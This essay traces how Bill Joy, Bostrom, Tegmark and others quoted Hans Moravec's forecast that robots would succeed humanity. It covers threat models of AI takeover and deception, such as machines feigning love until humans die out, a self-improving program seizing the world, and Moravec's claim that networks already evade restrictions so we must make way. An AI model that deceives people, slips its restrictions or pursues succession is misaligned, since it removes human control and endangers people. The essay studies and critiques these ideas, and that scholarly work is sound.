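The word "extinction" is fair if it means that no biological human beings are left alive. Moravec wrote that robots could displace us from existence. In the interview that Elon University reproduces, he did not think humanity would last long once machines in space had begun expanding towards Earth. He also did not expect his safeguards to hold for good, which weakens the objection that these forecasts apply only if the safeguards fail and that Joy should have considered the safeguards first. On page 154 of the book, in a passage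 that Fehlinger copied out, Moravec writes that the "genteel earthling lifestyle cannot last forever" and that sooner or later something among the Exes "will come back to bite". Chapter 5 as a whole therefore describes a longer and much more pleasant interval than Joy's essay suggests, but with the same outcome.

The word "clearly" is harder to defend. Moravec was confident, but he told Platt that his projection had a probability of 50 percent or more, which leaves considerable room for error. Joy may also mean either that Moravec finds the outcome clear or that Joy himself does after reading Moravec. A few pages later, Joy asks how high the risk of extinction is and quotes the philosopher John Leslie's figure of at least 30 percent and Kurzweil's hope of "a better than even chance of making it through". Moravec's figure, published in an earlier issue of the same magazine, would have been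 relevant there too.

Joy's summary also shortens the extract's "biological humans" to "humans". Moravec expected there to be other kinds of humans, such as people who had moved their minds into machines, so the adjective is not redundant, though most people would think it is. If Joy had kept it, both men could have accepted his statement of the prediction, and he would not have conceded anything about whether an uploaded person is still human. Garreau reports Joy suggesting that technology could cause "something like extinction", a looser phrase that fits Moravec's forecast better than the one in the essay.

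Readers noticed almost at once that the end of humanity could mean different things. On a mailing list in March 2000, one contributor expected many of the others to dislike Joy's essay because Joy thought the end of humanity "can and should be prevented". The reply, *Re: The Future Doesn't Need Us*, began by distinguishing the end of "humanity as we know it" from other possible meanings.

Moravec is partly to blame for the way Joy read him. He compares the robots to placental mammals, which came from another continent and inherited nothing from the marsupials they displaced. The comparison is wrong if the robots are our offspring. Otherwise, it is hard to see why we should be glad of them. Moravec presumably used the marsupials only to show how a small advantage can decide a competition, but anyone who reads that passage without the pages on mind children will take the robots for invaders.

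### Dreams, warnings and dates

Joy mentions Moravec several more times. He says that he was talking and thinking about "Kurzweil, Kaczynski, and Moravec" when he remembered the Borg, the half-robotic villains of *Star Trek*, and a novel about a man-made plague. Later he calculates that by 2030 computers will be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of his day, "sufficient to implement the dreams of Kurzweil and Moravec". The word "dreams" is the nearest Joy comes to saying that Moravec wants the future he describes, but it is only a faint hint, since Joy has already called that future a dystopia.

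Based on this calculation, Joy thinks the growth in computing power could make an intelligent robot possible by 2030. Moravec expected humanlike reasoning later, in about 2040.

Joy then quotes the historian George Dyson, whose *Darwin Among the Machines* had appeared shortly before. Dyson describes evolution as a game between human beings, nature and machines. He says he is firmly on the side of nature, but suspects that nature "is on the side of the machines". Joy writes that Dyson "warns" of this, and that Moravec "agrees, believing we may well not survive the encounter" with a superior robot species.

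Joy writes that Dyson "warns" and that Moravec "agrees". Moravec would agree with Dyson that nature is on the machines' side, since he expected natural selection to favour them. He would not agree with the warning, because he was on their side too. Joy does not say that Moravec "warns", but the effect on a reader is much the same as if he had.

Joy also omits the condition here. He takes "encounter" and "superior" from the opening sentence of the marsupial passage, but leaves out the free market that was supposed to make the passage apply to us and the taxes that might save us. "May well not survive" is a fairer account of Moravec's confidence than "clearly face extinction", so the two summaries err in different directions. Someone who remembered the extract could easily supply what is missing, and Joy refers back to it with "As we have seen", but anyone who quoted only this sentence would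 be passing on an unconditional prediction.

Joy's last mention of Moravec contains a mistake. Joy is discussing the proposal that humanity should spread through the galaxy in order to survive. He says that if we take Kurzweil and Moravec "at their word", this might be necessary by the middle of the century. But Moravec expected people to be settling into retirement by then. Earth would be the safest place for them, because the laws and police clauses apply there and the untamed machines are in space. Moravec expected the Exes to eat humans who left Earth late. Joy objects to the proposal because our problems may follow us into space, but on Moravec's account the dangerous machines would already be there.

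### The reason Joy left out

Soon after the pairing with Dyson, Joy turns to the hope of living almost forever by downloading our minds into machines. He doubts that we would still be ourselves, or even human. He thinks it far more likely "that the robots would in no sense be our children" and that we would lose our humanity along the way.

That directly denies Moravec's main reason for welcoming the machines, and Joy clearly marks it as his own opinion. But nobody in the essay has claimed that the robots would be our children, so a reader cannot tell that Joy is answering someone, or that it is Moravec, whom he has just quoted in support. He also puts the denial in a paragraph about downloading, whereas Moravec's claim was about robots that had never been human but had grown up among us and learned our skills.

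Joy answers briefly that a robot's existence would not be like a human one "in any sense that we understand". Moravec could agree, since he thought the Exes would be stranger than he could imagine, and still say that a family may have descendants whose lives its founders would not understand. Joy needed to show that the machines would lose what matters. He comes close in a passage he takes from Drexler about microscopic replicators, where Drexler observes that they might be "superior in an evolutionary sense" without being valuable. Applied to the marsupials, this point would have been an excellent reply to Moravec, because the northern mammals' greater ability to survive does not mean the world was better for having them instead.

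A defender of Joy can say that he needed only Moravec's forecast, because Moravec's feelings have no bearing on whether a free market would price human beings out of existence. Joy reported the forecast with its condition and its "breathing room", then rejected the idea that would make the outcome acceptable. He was writing about three technologies and could not describe the philosophy of everyone he cited.

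Moravec is the one roboticist whom Joy quotes at length, but Joy never says that Moravec welcomed the future he described. He had room to say so, since the essay was 20,000 words long according to Markoff (2000), who reported on it as it went on sale, and Joy included other people's attitudes. He tells us that Kurzweil foresaw a utopia. He also flew to Los Angeles to consult Danny Hillis, a designer of supercomputers, who told him over dinner that the changes would come gradually and that we would get used to them. Joy quotes Hillis's remark that he would take a body of silicon if it let him live to 200, and concludes that Hillis "was at peace with this process". Moravec was more positive than Hillis, and even a catalogue description of his book includes the statement that "his is not a bleak vision".

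The first people to report on Joy's essay did not present Moravec as a prophet of doom. Markoff accurately lists him with Kurzweil and Dyson as writers who had recently discussed machines that might compete with us for resources, but doesn't mention what any of them wanted. *Bill Joy on the threats of technology*, a post to the mailing list nettime by cisler (2000), comes closer to their views. It says that Kurzweil and Moravec "seem to view humans as part of the transition to smart machines", having picked up from Joy's hints that both were fairly calm about it. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* complains that sensationalists had seized on the quotation from Kaczynski, and its own summary does not mention Moravec. None of these three reports mentions that Moravec approved of machines succeeding humans, and their readers could not have learned it from Joy.

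The essay therefore gives a fairly good account of Moravec's forecast but misleads readers about what he thought of it. Joy presents him as support for Kaczynski, calls his prediction a dystopia and portrays him as agreeing with a warning. Readers would naturally conclude that a leading roboticist was appalled by where his field was going. He was not, and Joy could have made that clear in a single clause.

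The clause would also have strengthened Joy's argument. Kaczynski hated the technological future and Moravec longed for it, and a forecast is more persuasive when two such people agree on it than when it comes from two people who share a fear. The clause would have changed Joy's diagnosis as well. He asks why others are not more worried, and part of his answer is that people have grown used to scientific breakthroughs and accept whatever is new without question. But Moravec had been questioning this development for more than twenty years. He was calm because he had decided that the result would be good, and louder warnings would not have changed his mind.

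Relinquishment is especially vulnerable to people who see robots as humanity's children. Joy relies on scientists to take an oath, refuse dangerous work and report colleagues who continue it, even if they suffer greatly for doing so. Such an oath restrains only people who agree about what counts as harm. A roboticist who held this view could swear it sincerely and keep building robots, because he would believe he was helping to raise those children.

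## Moravec's own answers and the other replies to Joy

Moravec did not say that Bill Joy had misrepresented him when both men spoke at a Stanford symposium on 1 April 2000, a few weeks after Joy's essay appeared. He argued against Joy's fears and remedy, but did not mention the quotation from *Robot* or what Joy had left out. He made no such complaint in his later articles and interviews either, and in 2026 he still expected machines to take our place.

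### The Stanford symposium

*Will spiritual robots replace humanity by 2100?* (Zero Powers, 2000) announced a free afternoon event organised by Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Foresight Institute's *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online* lists the speakers as Hofstadter, Moravec, Joy, Ray Kurzweil, the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, the computer scientists John Holland and John Koza, the astronomer Frank Drake, and Kevin Kelly of *Wired*. The notice traces the question in the title to recent books by Kurzweil and Moravec, so Moravec was there to defend his own forecast as well as comment on Joy's.

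The unnamed speaker in a transcript at organism.earth is evidently Moravec, since he describes Moravec's robots and plans as his own. He began by answering Joy, saying that many people were apprehensive about the future largely because they feared change. He said Alfred Nobel must have had similar worries when he invented dynamite. Moravec argued that dynamite in effect reproduces itself, because books spread the knowledge of how to make it, yet societies have developed ways to deal with people who misuse it. He compared these defenses to the immune systems that organisms evolved once other organisms began to eat them.

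He applied the same reasoning to engineered diseases. Someone might create one, most likely in a military laboratory, and it might do "considerable damage", but a thousand times as many people would then work on stopping it. Nanotechnology might counter biotechnology, and robotics could let people escape the dangers of both, because those who had uploaded their minds would have no bodies to infect.

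The comparison with dynamite misses Joy's main worry, which was that a technology such as an engineered germ could keep spreading without its maker. Knowledge of dynamite can spread, but each explosion takes a new bomb. The immune system is not a very comforting model either, because it evolved through the deaths of creatures that lacked one. Moravec accepted that people would sort out some of the new possibilities by trial and error, which works only if some people survive the errors.

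Moravec had a better argument against relinquishment. Like Joy, he thought that people could develop the dangerous technologies on a small scale without special materials, and he concluded that "the possibility of stopping them is essentially zero". Even a slight improvement would let one company grow at another's expense. He recalled the slogan for American companies facing Japanese competition in the late 1980s: "Either automate, emigrate, or evaporate." But if anyone can develop a technology in a small laboratory, that makes it dangerous as well as hard to ban. Even if Moravec was right that Joy's remedy would fail, his argument did not show that the danger was any smaller.

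Most of the rest of the talk was about practical robots, especially vacuum cleaners. Moravec went quickly through the four generations of universal robot and gave the example of a machine that knows its owner likes *The X-Files*. He did not say that robots might displace people from existence, or call robots our children. Joy had reported the possible displacement but not Moravec's approval of it. Someone who heard only the talk might have thought that the two men disagreed about whether humans would disappear, but much of their disagreement was about whether that would be bad.

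The Integrity Papers' *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000), an attendee's account of the day, estimates the crowd at 700 to 800. It says that in the later discussion Moravec grabbed the microphone at every chance and was "totally gleeful" about what robots might do. It mentions no complaint by Moravec about Joy, but this is only weak evidence that he made none, because the account is unreliable on details. For example, it says that computers were at 10 MIPS and needed 1,000 to match living things, whereas in the transcript Moravec says that 1,000 MIPS had already arrived and was about equivalent to a guppy.

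According to The Integrity Papers, Joy clashed mainly with Merkle, who evaded Joy's question about whether nanotechnology was mainly offensive or defensive. Kurzweil read out a mock press release in which Joy gave up all hardware and software development. Less than half an hour later, Kurzweil conceded that pursuing every line of research at full speed was probably naive, and that some caution was wise. Moravec said that Kurzweil had already made almost all of Moravec's points, but preferred to reach machine intelligence by reverse-engineering the brain.

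### What Moravec went on to write

Eight months after the symposium, Moravec repeated the passage about displacement and bowing out from his synopsis of *Robot* in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000). He changed little, but called the machines humanity's "best chance" for a long-term future instead of its "best hope". The passage hardly needed changing, even if he thought Joy had made people mistake him for an alarmist and wanted to use the paper to correct them. Its three short paragraphs already gave his prediction, his approval of it, his reason for approving and humanity's comfortable retirement.

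Moravec was willing to complain about other critics. In an interview with the website frontwheeldrive, which Molloy (2001), in *Robots Rising*, copied to a mailing list, he said that he greatly respected Roger Penrose but that Penrose had got hold of "the wrong end of the stick" about AI. The interviewer did not ask him about Joy, but did ask whether he would do all he could to help the robot revolution along, and he answered, "Yes, in every day, in every way."

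By 2008 Moravec was giving a gentler version of the forecast. In Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots*, he wrote that robots would outperform us at everything and that people would probably live like "today's comfortable retirees". He called the machines "our artificial progeny" but did not say that humans would fade away after their retirement. Authors may leave out some of their own opinions for a particular audience, but Joy had less freedom to do so because he was reporting someone else's.

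Moravec's failure to complain is some evidence that Joy quoted him accurately, because authors tend to notice when someone has altered their sentences. It doesn't show that Joy was fair to him. Joy left out Moravec's approval of robots succeeding humans, which misled readers but not Moravec himself. Moravec may also not have cared that a magazine made him sound gloomy, since he attributed alarm to fear of change and thought nobody could stop the robots anyway.

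We can infer even less from his later silence, since he stopped commenting on almost everything. The essayist Gwern (2026) writes that Moravec has been publicly silent for almost two decades, in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, a list drawn up with the help of language models. According to 虎嗅网, Moravec had grown tired of travelling to persuade people and wanted to build the future instead of predicting it.

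### Other people's objections

In *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future*, the philosopher Max More wrote that Joy cited only Moravec on runaway AI, "perhaps because Moravec’s view is the most frightening available". Joy also quoted George Dyson and Danny Hillis on intelligent machines, so "only" is too strong, but Moravec's is the forecast he presents at length. More did not dismiss the danger, and he wanted people to put more thought into ways of limiting independent superintelligent machines.

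More's complaint would hold even if Joy had quoted Moravec perfectly, since readers could still mistake an unusual roboticist for a typical one. Joy correctly called Moravec a leader in robotics, but other leaders disagreed with Moravec. Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia* reports that Raj Reddy, who founded the institute where Moravec worked, expected none of the predictions of Joy, Kurzweil or Moravec to come true. Reddy did not think society would invest billions of dollars in robots that exceeded human abilities.

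Reddy's argument looks much weaker now, given the spending on AI chips that Gwern calls a "multi-billion dollar GPU boom". That spending also undermines part of what Moravec said at Stanford, which relied on the new technologies being cheap enough to develop on a small scale. Anyone trying to stop the largest AI systems would now have expensive equipment to look for, but would also face much richer opponents.

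John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who wrote together about technology and society, thought that alarmists and enthusiasts both accepted the same forecasts and overlooked society's power to respond. Their example was nuclear power in the 1950s. Futurists promised a small reactor in every home, and some also predicted the end of power monopolies and the death of the city. Pessimists expected a nuclear apocalypse.

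Joy and Moravec do share a forecast and differ in how they feel about it, but the complaint about society fits Moravec less well. Much of the chapter Joy quoted is about how governments could respond with taxes, pensions and laws. At Stanford, Moravec had also argued that societies develop defences against dangerous inventions. He leaves society out only later in his account, when the machines in space are beyond any government's reach.

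The nuclear example is also less reassuring than it seems, because the home reactors never came but the weapons still exist, and the apocalypse could still happen. In *The Invisible Future*, a longer version of their reply, Brown and Duguid point out that Einstein and Oppenheimer, who were hardly Luddites, were among those who warned about nuclear technology. This counts against Moravec's view that alarm is mostly fear of change, since Oppenheimer had helped bring the change about and was worried because he understood it.

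### Reasoning before housework

Moravec expected capable household robots first and humanlike reasoning last, in about 2040. So far events have gone nearly the other way round.

At Stanford, Moravec predicted that industrial vehicles would navigate by three-dimensional maps within five years and that customers would eventually use hundreds of thousands of these vehicles. His company, Seegrid, had sold its first dozen by late 2007. He also planned a vacuum cleaner that would explore and map a house by itself before 2010. 虎嗅网 reports that his current vacuum, a Roborock, is the first to do what he had hoped for in the 1980s.

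Moravec's forecast for the universal robot has done worse. In December 2000 he expected the robot "perhaps by 2010", and in the 2001 interview he allowed until 2018. In 2008 he returned to 2010, even though he had by then raised his figure for the computing power of its lizardlike mind from 5,000 to 20,000 MIPS. The Roborock vacuum cleaner works in homes, so Gwern's description of robotics in 2026 as still "confined to the factory" is too strong, but a vacuum cleaner is a long way from a machine that can do almost any simple chore.

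Language models, by contrast, already "write, code, and reason well", according to Gwern. Moravec came closest to predicting this in 2001, when he said that soon after 2018 the sceptics would be able to argue with "wily conversational programs". ChatGPT appeared in 2022, so this passing remark has proved more accurate than his dates for robots.

Moravec put reasoning last because he thought a program's symbols meant nothing until something connected them to the physical world. A medical program, for instance, needs a doctor to enter the symptoms and carry out the treatment. In his plan, a robot's simulation of its surroundings would make this connection, so general reasoning had to wait until robots had good simulators. Language models, however, learned to reason from data without first learning physical tasks such as housework.

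Gwern asks whether this refutes the idea that human-level intelligence needs a body. Moravec made a weaker claim in 2000. He recommended following the path of evolution because it "demands no great theories or insights", which makes robotics a dependable route to intelligence but not the only one. His broader claim, that intelligence would follow once computers were powerful enough, has held up very well.

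The change of order matters for his reassurances. On his timetable, people would have had about thirty years with robots as clever as lizards, mice and monkeys before meeting one that could reason like a person. They could have used those years to find out which safeguards worked.

### Moravec in 2026

The July 2026 article in 虎嗅网 retells an interview that a journalist conducted at Moravec's home in Pennsylvania that April. It is very probably the interview that Gwern mentions and apparently expected to appear in *New York* magazine. The article translates Moravec's answers into Chinese, so small details of wording are weak evidence of what he said.

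Moravec told the journalist that AI was broadly on track and would not take much longer. But he had been wrong about how people would build it, having expected engineers to write separate modules that allowed or forbade particular kinds of behaviour. Modern systems are neural networks, which develop their abilities from data. Geoffrey Hinton had worked on such networks along the same corridor at Carnegie Mellon in the 1980s, and Moravec had not taken them seriously. They reminded him of a cargo cult, whose followers build bamboo control towers in the hope that aeroplanes will come. The networks copied something about the brain's form without anyone understanding how the brain worked, and he was surprised when they succeeded.

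This error undermines the safeguards in *Robot*, which depended on people choosing every nuance of a machine's motives. Moravec now thinks people cannot control neural networks that precisely. He points out that the networks already get around the restrictions people put on them, and concludes that we will have to make way for them whatever we do. Yudkowsky raised much the same problem in 1999.

Moravec's acceptance of succession has not changed. When asked how he felt about it, he recalled a debate in Germany with Joseph Weizenbaum, who had told the audience that they were discussing the genocide of biological humans. Moravec remembered thinking that no species lasts forever. He defended the outcome even under so harsh a description, and did not protest that Weizenbaum had misdescribed his views. His defence is weak, because the fact that every person eventually dies does not excuse killing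 someone.

The loss of control weakens Moravec's promise of a comfortable retirement more than his claim that the machines are our children. Networks that learn from what people have written and said arguably inherit more of our culture than hand-written modules would have. But if nobody can set their motives, people will have to hope that the machines choose to look after them.

虎嗅网 describes Moravec as calmer than he was at Stanford and slightly embarrassed by his old excitement. He has myasthenia gravis, a muscle-weakening disease, and spends much of his day talking to ChatGPT about nuclear power and starships. He is delighted that AI is advancing without any effort from him. He does not want to upload his mind, which he thinks sounds uncomfortable and a little painful, and says he never expected to live long enough to do it.

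When Joy shortened *Robot*'s safeguards in 2000, he obscured a plan that Moravec then believed in. Moravec no longer trusts that plan, so anyone who quotes the book today should say when he proposed the safeguards and not present them as his current view.

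## How later books used Moravec, 2002 to 2019

The best-known writers on AI risk after Joy treated Moravec more carefully than Joy had. Bostrom cited him for estimates of computing power and for ideas about how machine minds might evolve. He also argued against welcoming whatever evolution produces, but did not mention that Moravec had done much the same. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) said that Moravec welcomed the machines, then gave reasons to doubt that they would be worthy heirs. Both men cited Moravec's own books rather than Joy's extracts.

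Later writers' objections to Moravec are more informative than their citations of him. Moravec approved of the machines because he thought they would carry on what matters in humanity. Later writers objected that the machines would not do so if they felt nothing, only pretended to share our values, or competed with each other in ways that removed whatever we cared about.

### Computing power and superintelligence

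Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, used Moravec purely as a source of numbers. The paper, which a journal reprinted in 2006, compares estimates of the brain's processing power. A computer that simulated every neuron individually might need 10^17 operations per second. Moravec's figure was 10^14, the same as the 100 million MIPS in *Robot*. A brain has about 10^11 neurons, so his figure allows each of them 1,000 operations per second:

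10^14 ÷ 10^11 = 1,000

If computing power doubles every twelve to eighteen months, this thousandfold difference moves the date of a brain-sized computer by ten to fifteen years. Bostrom thought that machines might manage with so little computing power, but only if engineers replaced groups of neurons with more efficient programs. If they had to build a whole brain first, the saving would come only after human-level AI had arrived. Moravec's hopes don't affect this calculation, so leaving out his approval did no harm.

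Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) cites both of Moravec's books and one of his articles, again without quoting them. Bostrom mentions Joy's essay in a note and thanks Joy for discussions. But he had quoted *Robot* in an email discussion a year before Joy's essay appeared, and he did not use Joy's marsupial example.

One of the citations supports the claim that future civilisations may have vast computing power, which Bostrom needs for his argument that we may be living in a computer simulation. A civilisation with enough power could run many detailed simulations of its ancestors, and most minds like ours would then be simulated. Moravec had reasoned in the same way with Platt and found the idea comforting, but *Existential Risks* mentions only that he expected fast computers. The paper lists being in a simulation among the ways the world could end, because whoever runs a simulation can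 shut it down.

The other citation comes in a passage on badly programmed superintelligence. Bostrom imagines that someone asks the first superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem, and the machine turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing that person. He cites Moravec, along with Vinge and Kurzweil, only for the idea of a superintelligent machine, though a hurried reader could think the citation also covers the disaster.

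The paper leaves out the police clauses, Moravec's safeguard against such accidents, which rely on many robot companies having similar intelligence. Bostrom assumes that the first superintelligence might have an "enormous intellectual advantage" over everyone else. Which of them is right depends largely on how fast machines improve. The police clauses could work if progress is gradual and shared among many companies, but they are useless if one machine gets far ahead before the others can react.

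In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom defines an existential disaster as an outcome that would annihilate "Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. The usual definition counts human extinction. By Bostrom's, a permanent halt to technology would be an existential disaster, but mind children could replace humans without causing one, because they would also be intelligent life that originated on Earth. He also thought it probably impossible to prevent the development of a technology with large commercial potential, and he wanted superintelligence early because it could reduce other dangers. On these points he was closer to Moravec than to Joy.

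### What competition might remove

Bostrom worried about what machines would be like after competing with one another for a long time, though he did not object to machines as such. He outlined the argument in an appendix to *Existential Risks* and developed it in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004).

In one of Bostrom's two scenarios, uploaded people begin to hire specialists for parts of their own thinking. An uploaded person doesn't need to know arithmetic if she can rent better arithmetic from a company whenever she does her accounts. She then hires a language module to put her thoughts into words and an executive module to make her personal decisions. People who insist on doing these things themselves, like people who knit their own cardigans, lose out to more efficient competitors. The economy could end up full of brilliant systems that are not complete minds and feel nothing, which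 Bostrom calls, in a sense, "an uninhabited society".

In his other scenario the workers remain conscious but do only repetitive work, perhaps to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. They have no time for jokes, love, music or friendship, because anyone who made time for them would fall behind.

Bostrom argues that evolution's progress so far gives us no assurance against either of these outcomes, though he doesn't claim that either will happen. He calls the opposite belief "Panglossian", after Voltaire's incurable optimist. He considers whether play and art might survive as the peacock's tail does, by showing that their owner has resources to spare. He objects that peacocks have such tails because peahens choose mates by them, whereas uploads would reproduce by copying. Machines might also let auditors inspect them instead of relying on display, much as a borrower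 now shows a lender a bank statement instead of a Rolex. And some displays are not worth preserving, such as the Kwakiutl ceremonies at which chiefs competed by destroying their own wealth.

This also shows the narrow limits of Moravec's argument that Exes would behave decently to protect their reputations, because a trader that needs a reputation for honesty can be perfectly honest without enjoying anything.

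Bostrom cites both of Moravec's books just after suggesting that the future might have no place for minds of a human kind. In a note, he credits them only with "speculations on the future ecology of intelligent agents", which is accurate, as Moravec's pages on the Exes show. He didn't have to describe Moravec's feelings about these ideas, but doing so would have given the paper a real opponent, because the Panglossian it argues against is not a specific person.

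The label "Panglossian" would fit Moravec poorly, since he wrote in *Mind Children* that a mind hoping for immortality "must be prepared to adapt constantly from the inside". He foresaw much of what worried Bostrom but did not think it was a reason to stop.

Moravec and Bostrom also agreed that it makes no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon. Bostrom's objection to his uninhabited society is that it lacks "the right kind of machines", ones that are conscious and whose welfare matters, so it does not rest on a preference for biological minds.

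In a passage from *Mind Children* collected at organism.earth, Moravec wrote that he believed the awareness he already saw in robots' internal models of the world would "evolve into consciousness comparable with that of humans". His likely answer on consciousness is therefore that competition would preserve it rather than remove it, since any capable machine needs a model of the world. This answer works only if having such a model is enough to make a machine conscious. Even then, an economy of hired modules might divide the model among so many suppliers that no single system had one.

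Moravec had already proposed something like Bostrom's remedy for competition. In Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution*, governments would tax outsourcing and subsidise beings who enjoy their lives, so that enjoying life would no longer be a handicap. Moravec proposed a tax on robot companies, which he told Blair would need "a little bit of human collusion". He said international regulations, through something like the United Nations or the World Bank, could protect countries that could not control the companies themselves.

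Bostrom argues that collusion would have to include everybody, because a society that spends resources on pleasure will fall behind one that spends everything on growth. He concludes that only what he calls a singleton could enforce the rules. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, such as a democratic world government or a benevolent superintelligence. It would also need to control settlers in space. Bostrom suggests giving every colonist a fundamental desire to obey the basic laws and to pass that desire on to any offspring. The singleton could put off large-scale settlement until it knew how to do this.

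Moravec's plan fails at this point. His robot companies also start out with built-in laws, but he lets those laws lapse in space. Earth would be one of the societies that spend resources on pleasure, surrounded by Exes that do not.

Another of the paper's arguments might not apply to Moravec's pension. Bostrom warns that a guaranteed income for uploads would soon bankrupt a government that let them copy themselves freely. Their numbers could double within days, and even an economy spreading through space at the speed of light could not keep up. Moravec intended to withhold the pension from anyone who went beyond broad human limits, which would surely include anyone who copied themselves without limit.

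Even if the pensioners kept the Earth while the Exes took everything else, Bostrom would call the outcome a disaster, because the Exes would be using up matter and sunlight that happier beings might have enjoyed. Moravec would say that humanity's descendants were putting that matter and sunlight to use. The two disagree about whether a descendant has to enjoy its life for its success to be good, and more facts about competition would not settle that question.

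In Moravec's defense, he ended *Mind Children* by urging people to guide evolution. But the goal he chose was better foresight, and a machine could predict the far future without caring what happens in it.

### "Extinctionist" and "digital utopian"

*Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, which The New Atlantis published in 2003, used Moravec to show what kind of person wants to leave biological life behind. It placed him among "the extinctionists" with Gregory Paul and Earl Cox, who had written, "First we suffer, then we die." It also quoted Moravec on something he resented about himself, as evidence that such people want to escape "the tyranny of desire".

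The essay makes clear that Moravec approved of the machines and that its criticisms are not his. But calling him an extinctionist makes his reasons look like Paul and Cox's. They object to human life itself, while Moravec mainly welcomed the machines as children. A reader who knew him only by that label would think he wanted to be rid of people.

Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, chose a friendlier label. He writes that *Mind Children* "inspired a whole generation of digital utopians". These utopians see digital life as the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. They think the outcome is almost certain to be good if we let digital minds be free rather than trying to stop or enslave them.

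Moravec regarded the machines as a natural and desirable next step, but he also wanted to keep those on Earth in "disenfranchised bondage". Tegmark says digital utopians see no need to worry, whereas Moravec admitted his safeguards were unstable. The label "digital utopian" therefore fits *Mind Children* better than *Robot*. It is still defensible, because a book can inspire people who ignore its author's later precautions.

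*Life 3.0* also has first-hand evidence that some powerful people shared Moravec's attitude. At a party in Napa Valley in July 2015, Tegmark listened to Elon Musk and Larry Page of Google argue about AI into the early hours. Page defended the utopian position. Musk kept asking why Page was so confident that digital life would not destroy everything we care about. Page at times accused Musk of being "specieist", that is, of treating some forms of life as inferior because they were made of silicon.

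Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, had defended digital utopianism that January in Puerto Rico, at a conference that Tegmark helped to organise. These are Tegmark's recollections, and he disagreed with the people he was describing. Page was far better able than Moravec to pay for such machines. The median guess for human-level AI among researchers at the conference was 2055, about fifteen years later than Moravec's.

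Tegmark complains in the same chapter that journalists take quotations out of context to proclaim imminent doom. As a result, people who know each other's views only from the press think they disagree more than they do. Tegmark mostly avoids quoting Moravec out of context.

### Descendants or conquerors

Tegmark's fifth chapter describes a range of possible futures, including one he calls "Descendants". He introduces it with a sentence from *Mind Children* in which humans benefit for a time from the machines' work, but the machines eventually "seek their own fortunes while we, their aged parents, silently fade away". He did not take this quotation from Joy, whose extracts came from *Robot*. Tegmark says that Moravec supports this view, and he explains its appeal sympathetically. He writes that parents whose child is smarter than they are, and achieves what they could only dream of, are likely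 to be proud even if they will not live to see it all.

Tegmark then adds details of his own. Every human receives an adorable robotic child, who learns from its parents, adopts their values and makes them feel loved. A worldwide one-child policy gradually reduces the human population to nothing, though the policy may not be necessary, because people might be enjoying themselves too much to bother having children. A careful reader can tell from Tegmark's opening words, "In this spirit", that the story is no longer Moravec's, but this would be easy to miss.

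A reader who missed it would think Moravec's forecast gentler than it was. Nobody in the story dies early, whereas people would in the takeover from space that Moravec described to Platt. *Life 3.0* is faithful to its source, the earlier book, in which the parents fade away by themselves. But by the 1990s Moravec approved of something much harder to accept, so a test of his approval should have used the later forecast.

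Tegmark's main objection is that the descendants might be no better than conquerors. Viewed over billions of years, the two scenarios differ only in how the last humans are treated and what they believe will happen next. The charming robots might be waiting for us to die happy before they pursue their own plans. A superhuman machine could make us like it whatever its goals were, because human affections are easy to manipulate.

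In his synopsis of *Robot*, Moravec calls the machines "built in our image and likeness", and he would probably answer that people would choose the machines' motives. But his methods would not settle this doubt, because a robot that only pretended to love its owner would please them just as well as one that had learned to love in the way he suggested.

Tegmark compares any promise from the machines to a will with nobody left to enforce it. Moravec could reply that parents get no guarantees about their children either, but parents at least know that their children share their nature.

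Tegmark adapted a story from *Mind Children* to show that machines could be worthless heirs even if they deceived nobody. People receive a radio message from space containing a computer program. They run it, and it proves to be a self-improving AI that takes over the world. It covers the planets with factories and builds a shell around the sun to power enormous antennas. The last humans die believing that the machine must be doing something magnificent, but the antennas only rebroadcast the same message. Someone wrote it billions of years ago as a sick joke, and it has been destroying civilisations ever since.

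The AI in the story is extremely capable and good at spreading, but nobody would be glad to be replaced by it. Bostrom had made a similar point in 2004, arguing that if a plague killed every mammal, this would show that the plague was fitter, but not that the outcome was good.

Moravec's own story about the alien program is the best objection to his forecast. He could reply that the program is not our child, since it learned nothing from us. That would be a good answer if his machines stayed as we had raised them, but the Exes rewrite themselves under the pressure of competition. A machine that does nothing but copy itself may compete very well, and Moravec expected parasites among the Exes.

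Tegmark treats consciousness as irrelevant to whether AI is dangerous, because a driverless car that hits you does the same damage whether or not it feels anything. But he thinks consciousness matters greatly to whether we should be glad of our successors. He thinks an unconscious AI that eliminated humanity would arguably produce the worst outcome imaginable, because even if it filled the cosmos with splendid architecture, there would be nobody to find it beautiful.

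The distinction helps in judging how people quote Moravec. His approval of robot successors depends on whether they would be conscious, but Joy could use his forecast without settling that question, because people would die either way.

For readers who want some humans to survive no matter what, Tegmark describes a future in which an all-powerful AI keeps a few people as zoo animals. The AI could do this easily, but people design zoos more for the visitors than for the animals, so the surviving humans might not be happy.

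Despite these objections, Tegmark did not adopt Joy's remedy. He thought that only a global totalitarian state could enforce a broad renunciation of technology, because any group that refused to join would gradually gain enough wealth and power to take over. Moravec had said much the same at Stanford. Like Moravec, Tegmark considered AI safety work important, and he wanted researchers to start it decades before they needed the answers.

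## Moravec in the dispute over AI successors since 2023

Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a machine learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. He won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and is probably the most eminent researcher who now tells people not to fear AI successors. Two papers on AI risk attribute to Sutton sentences that Moravec wrote in his synopsis of *Robot*, and do not name Moravec in those passages. Both papers quote the claim that AIs could displace us from existence, and one also quotes the advice that we bow out.

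Sutton agrees with the sentences, so the mistake hardly misrepresents him. It misrepresents Moravec more, because his words now circulate without his reason for them or the safeguards that followed. In one of the papers, they are followed immediately by an argument against keeping machines in our service, although Moravec had planned to keep them there.

### Moravec's sentences under Sutton's name

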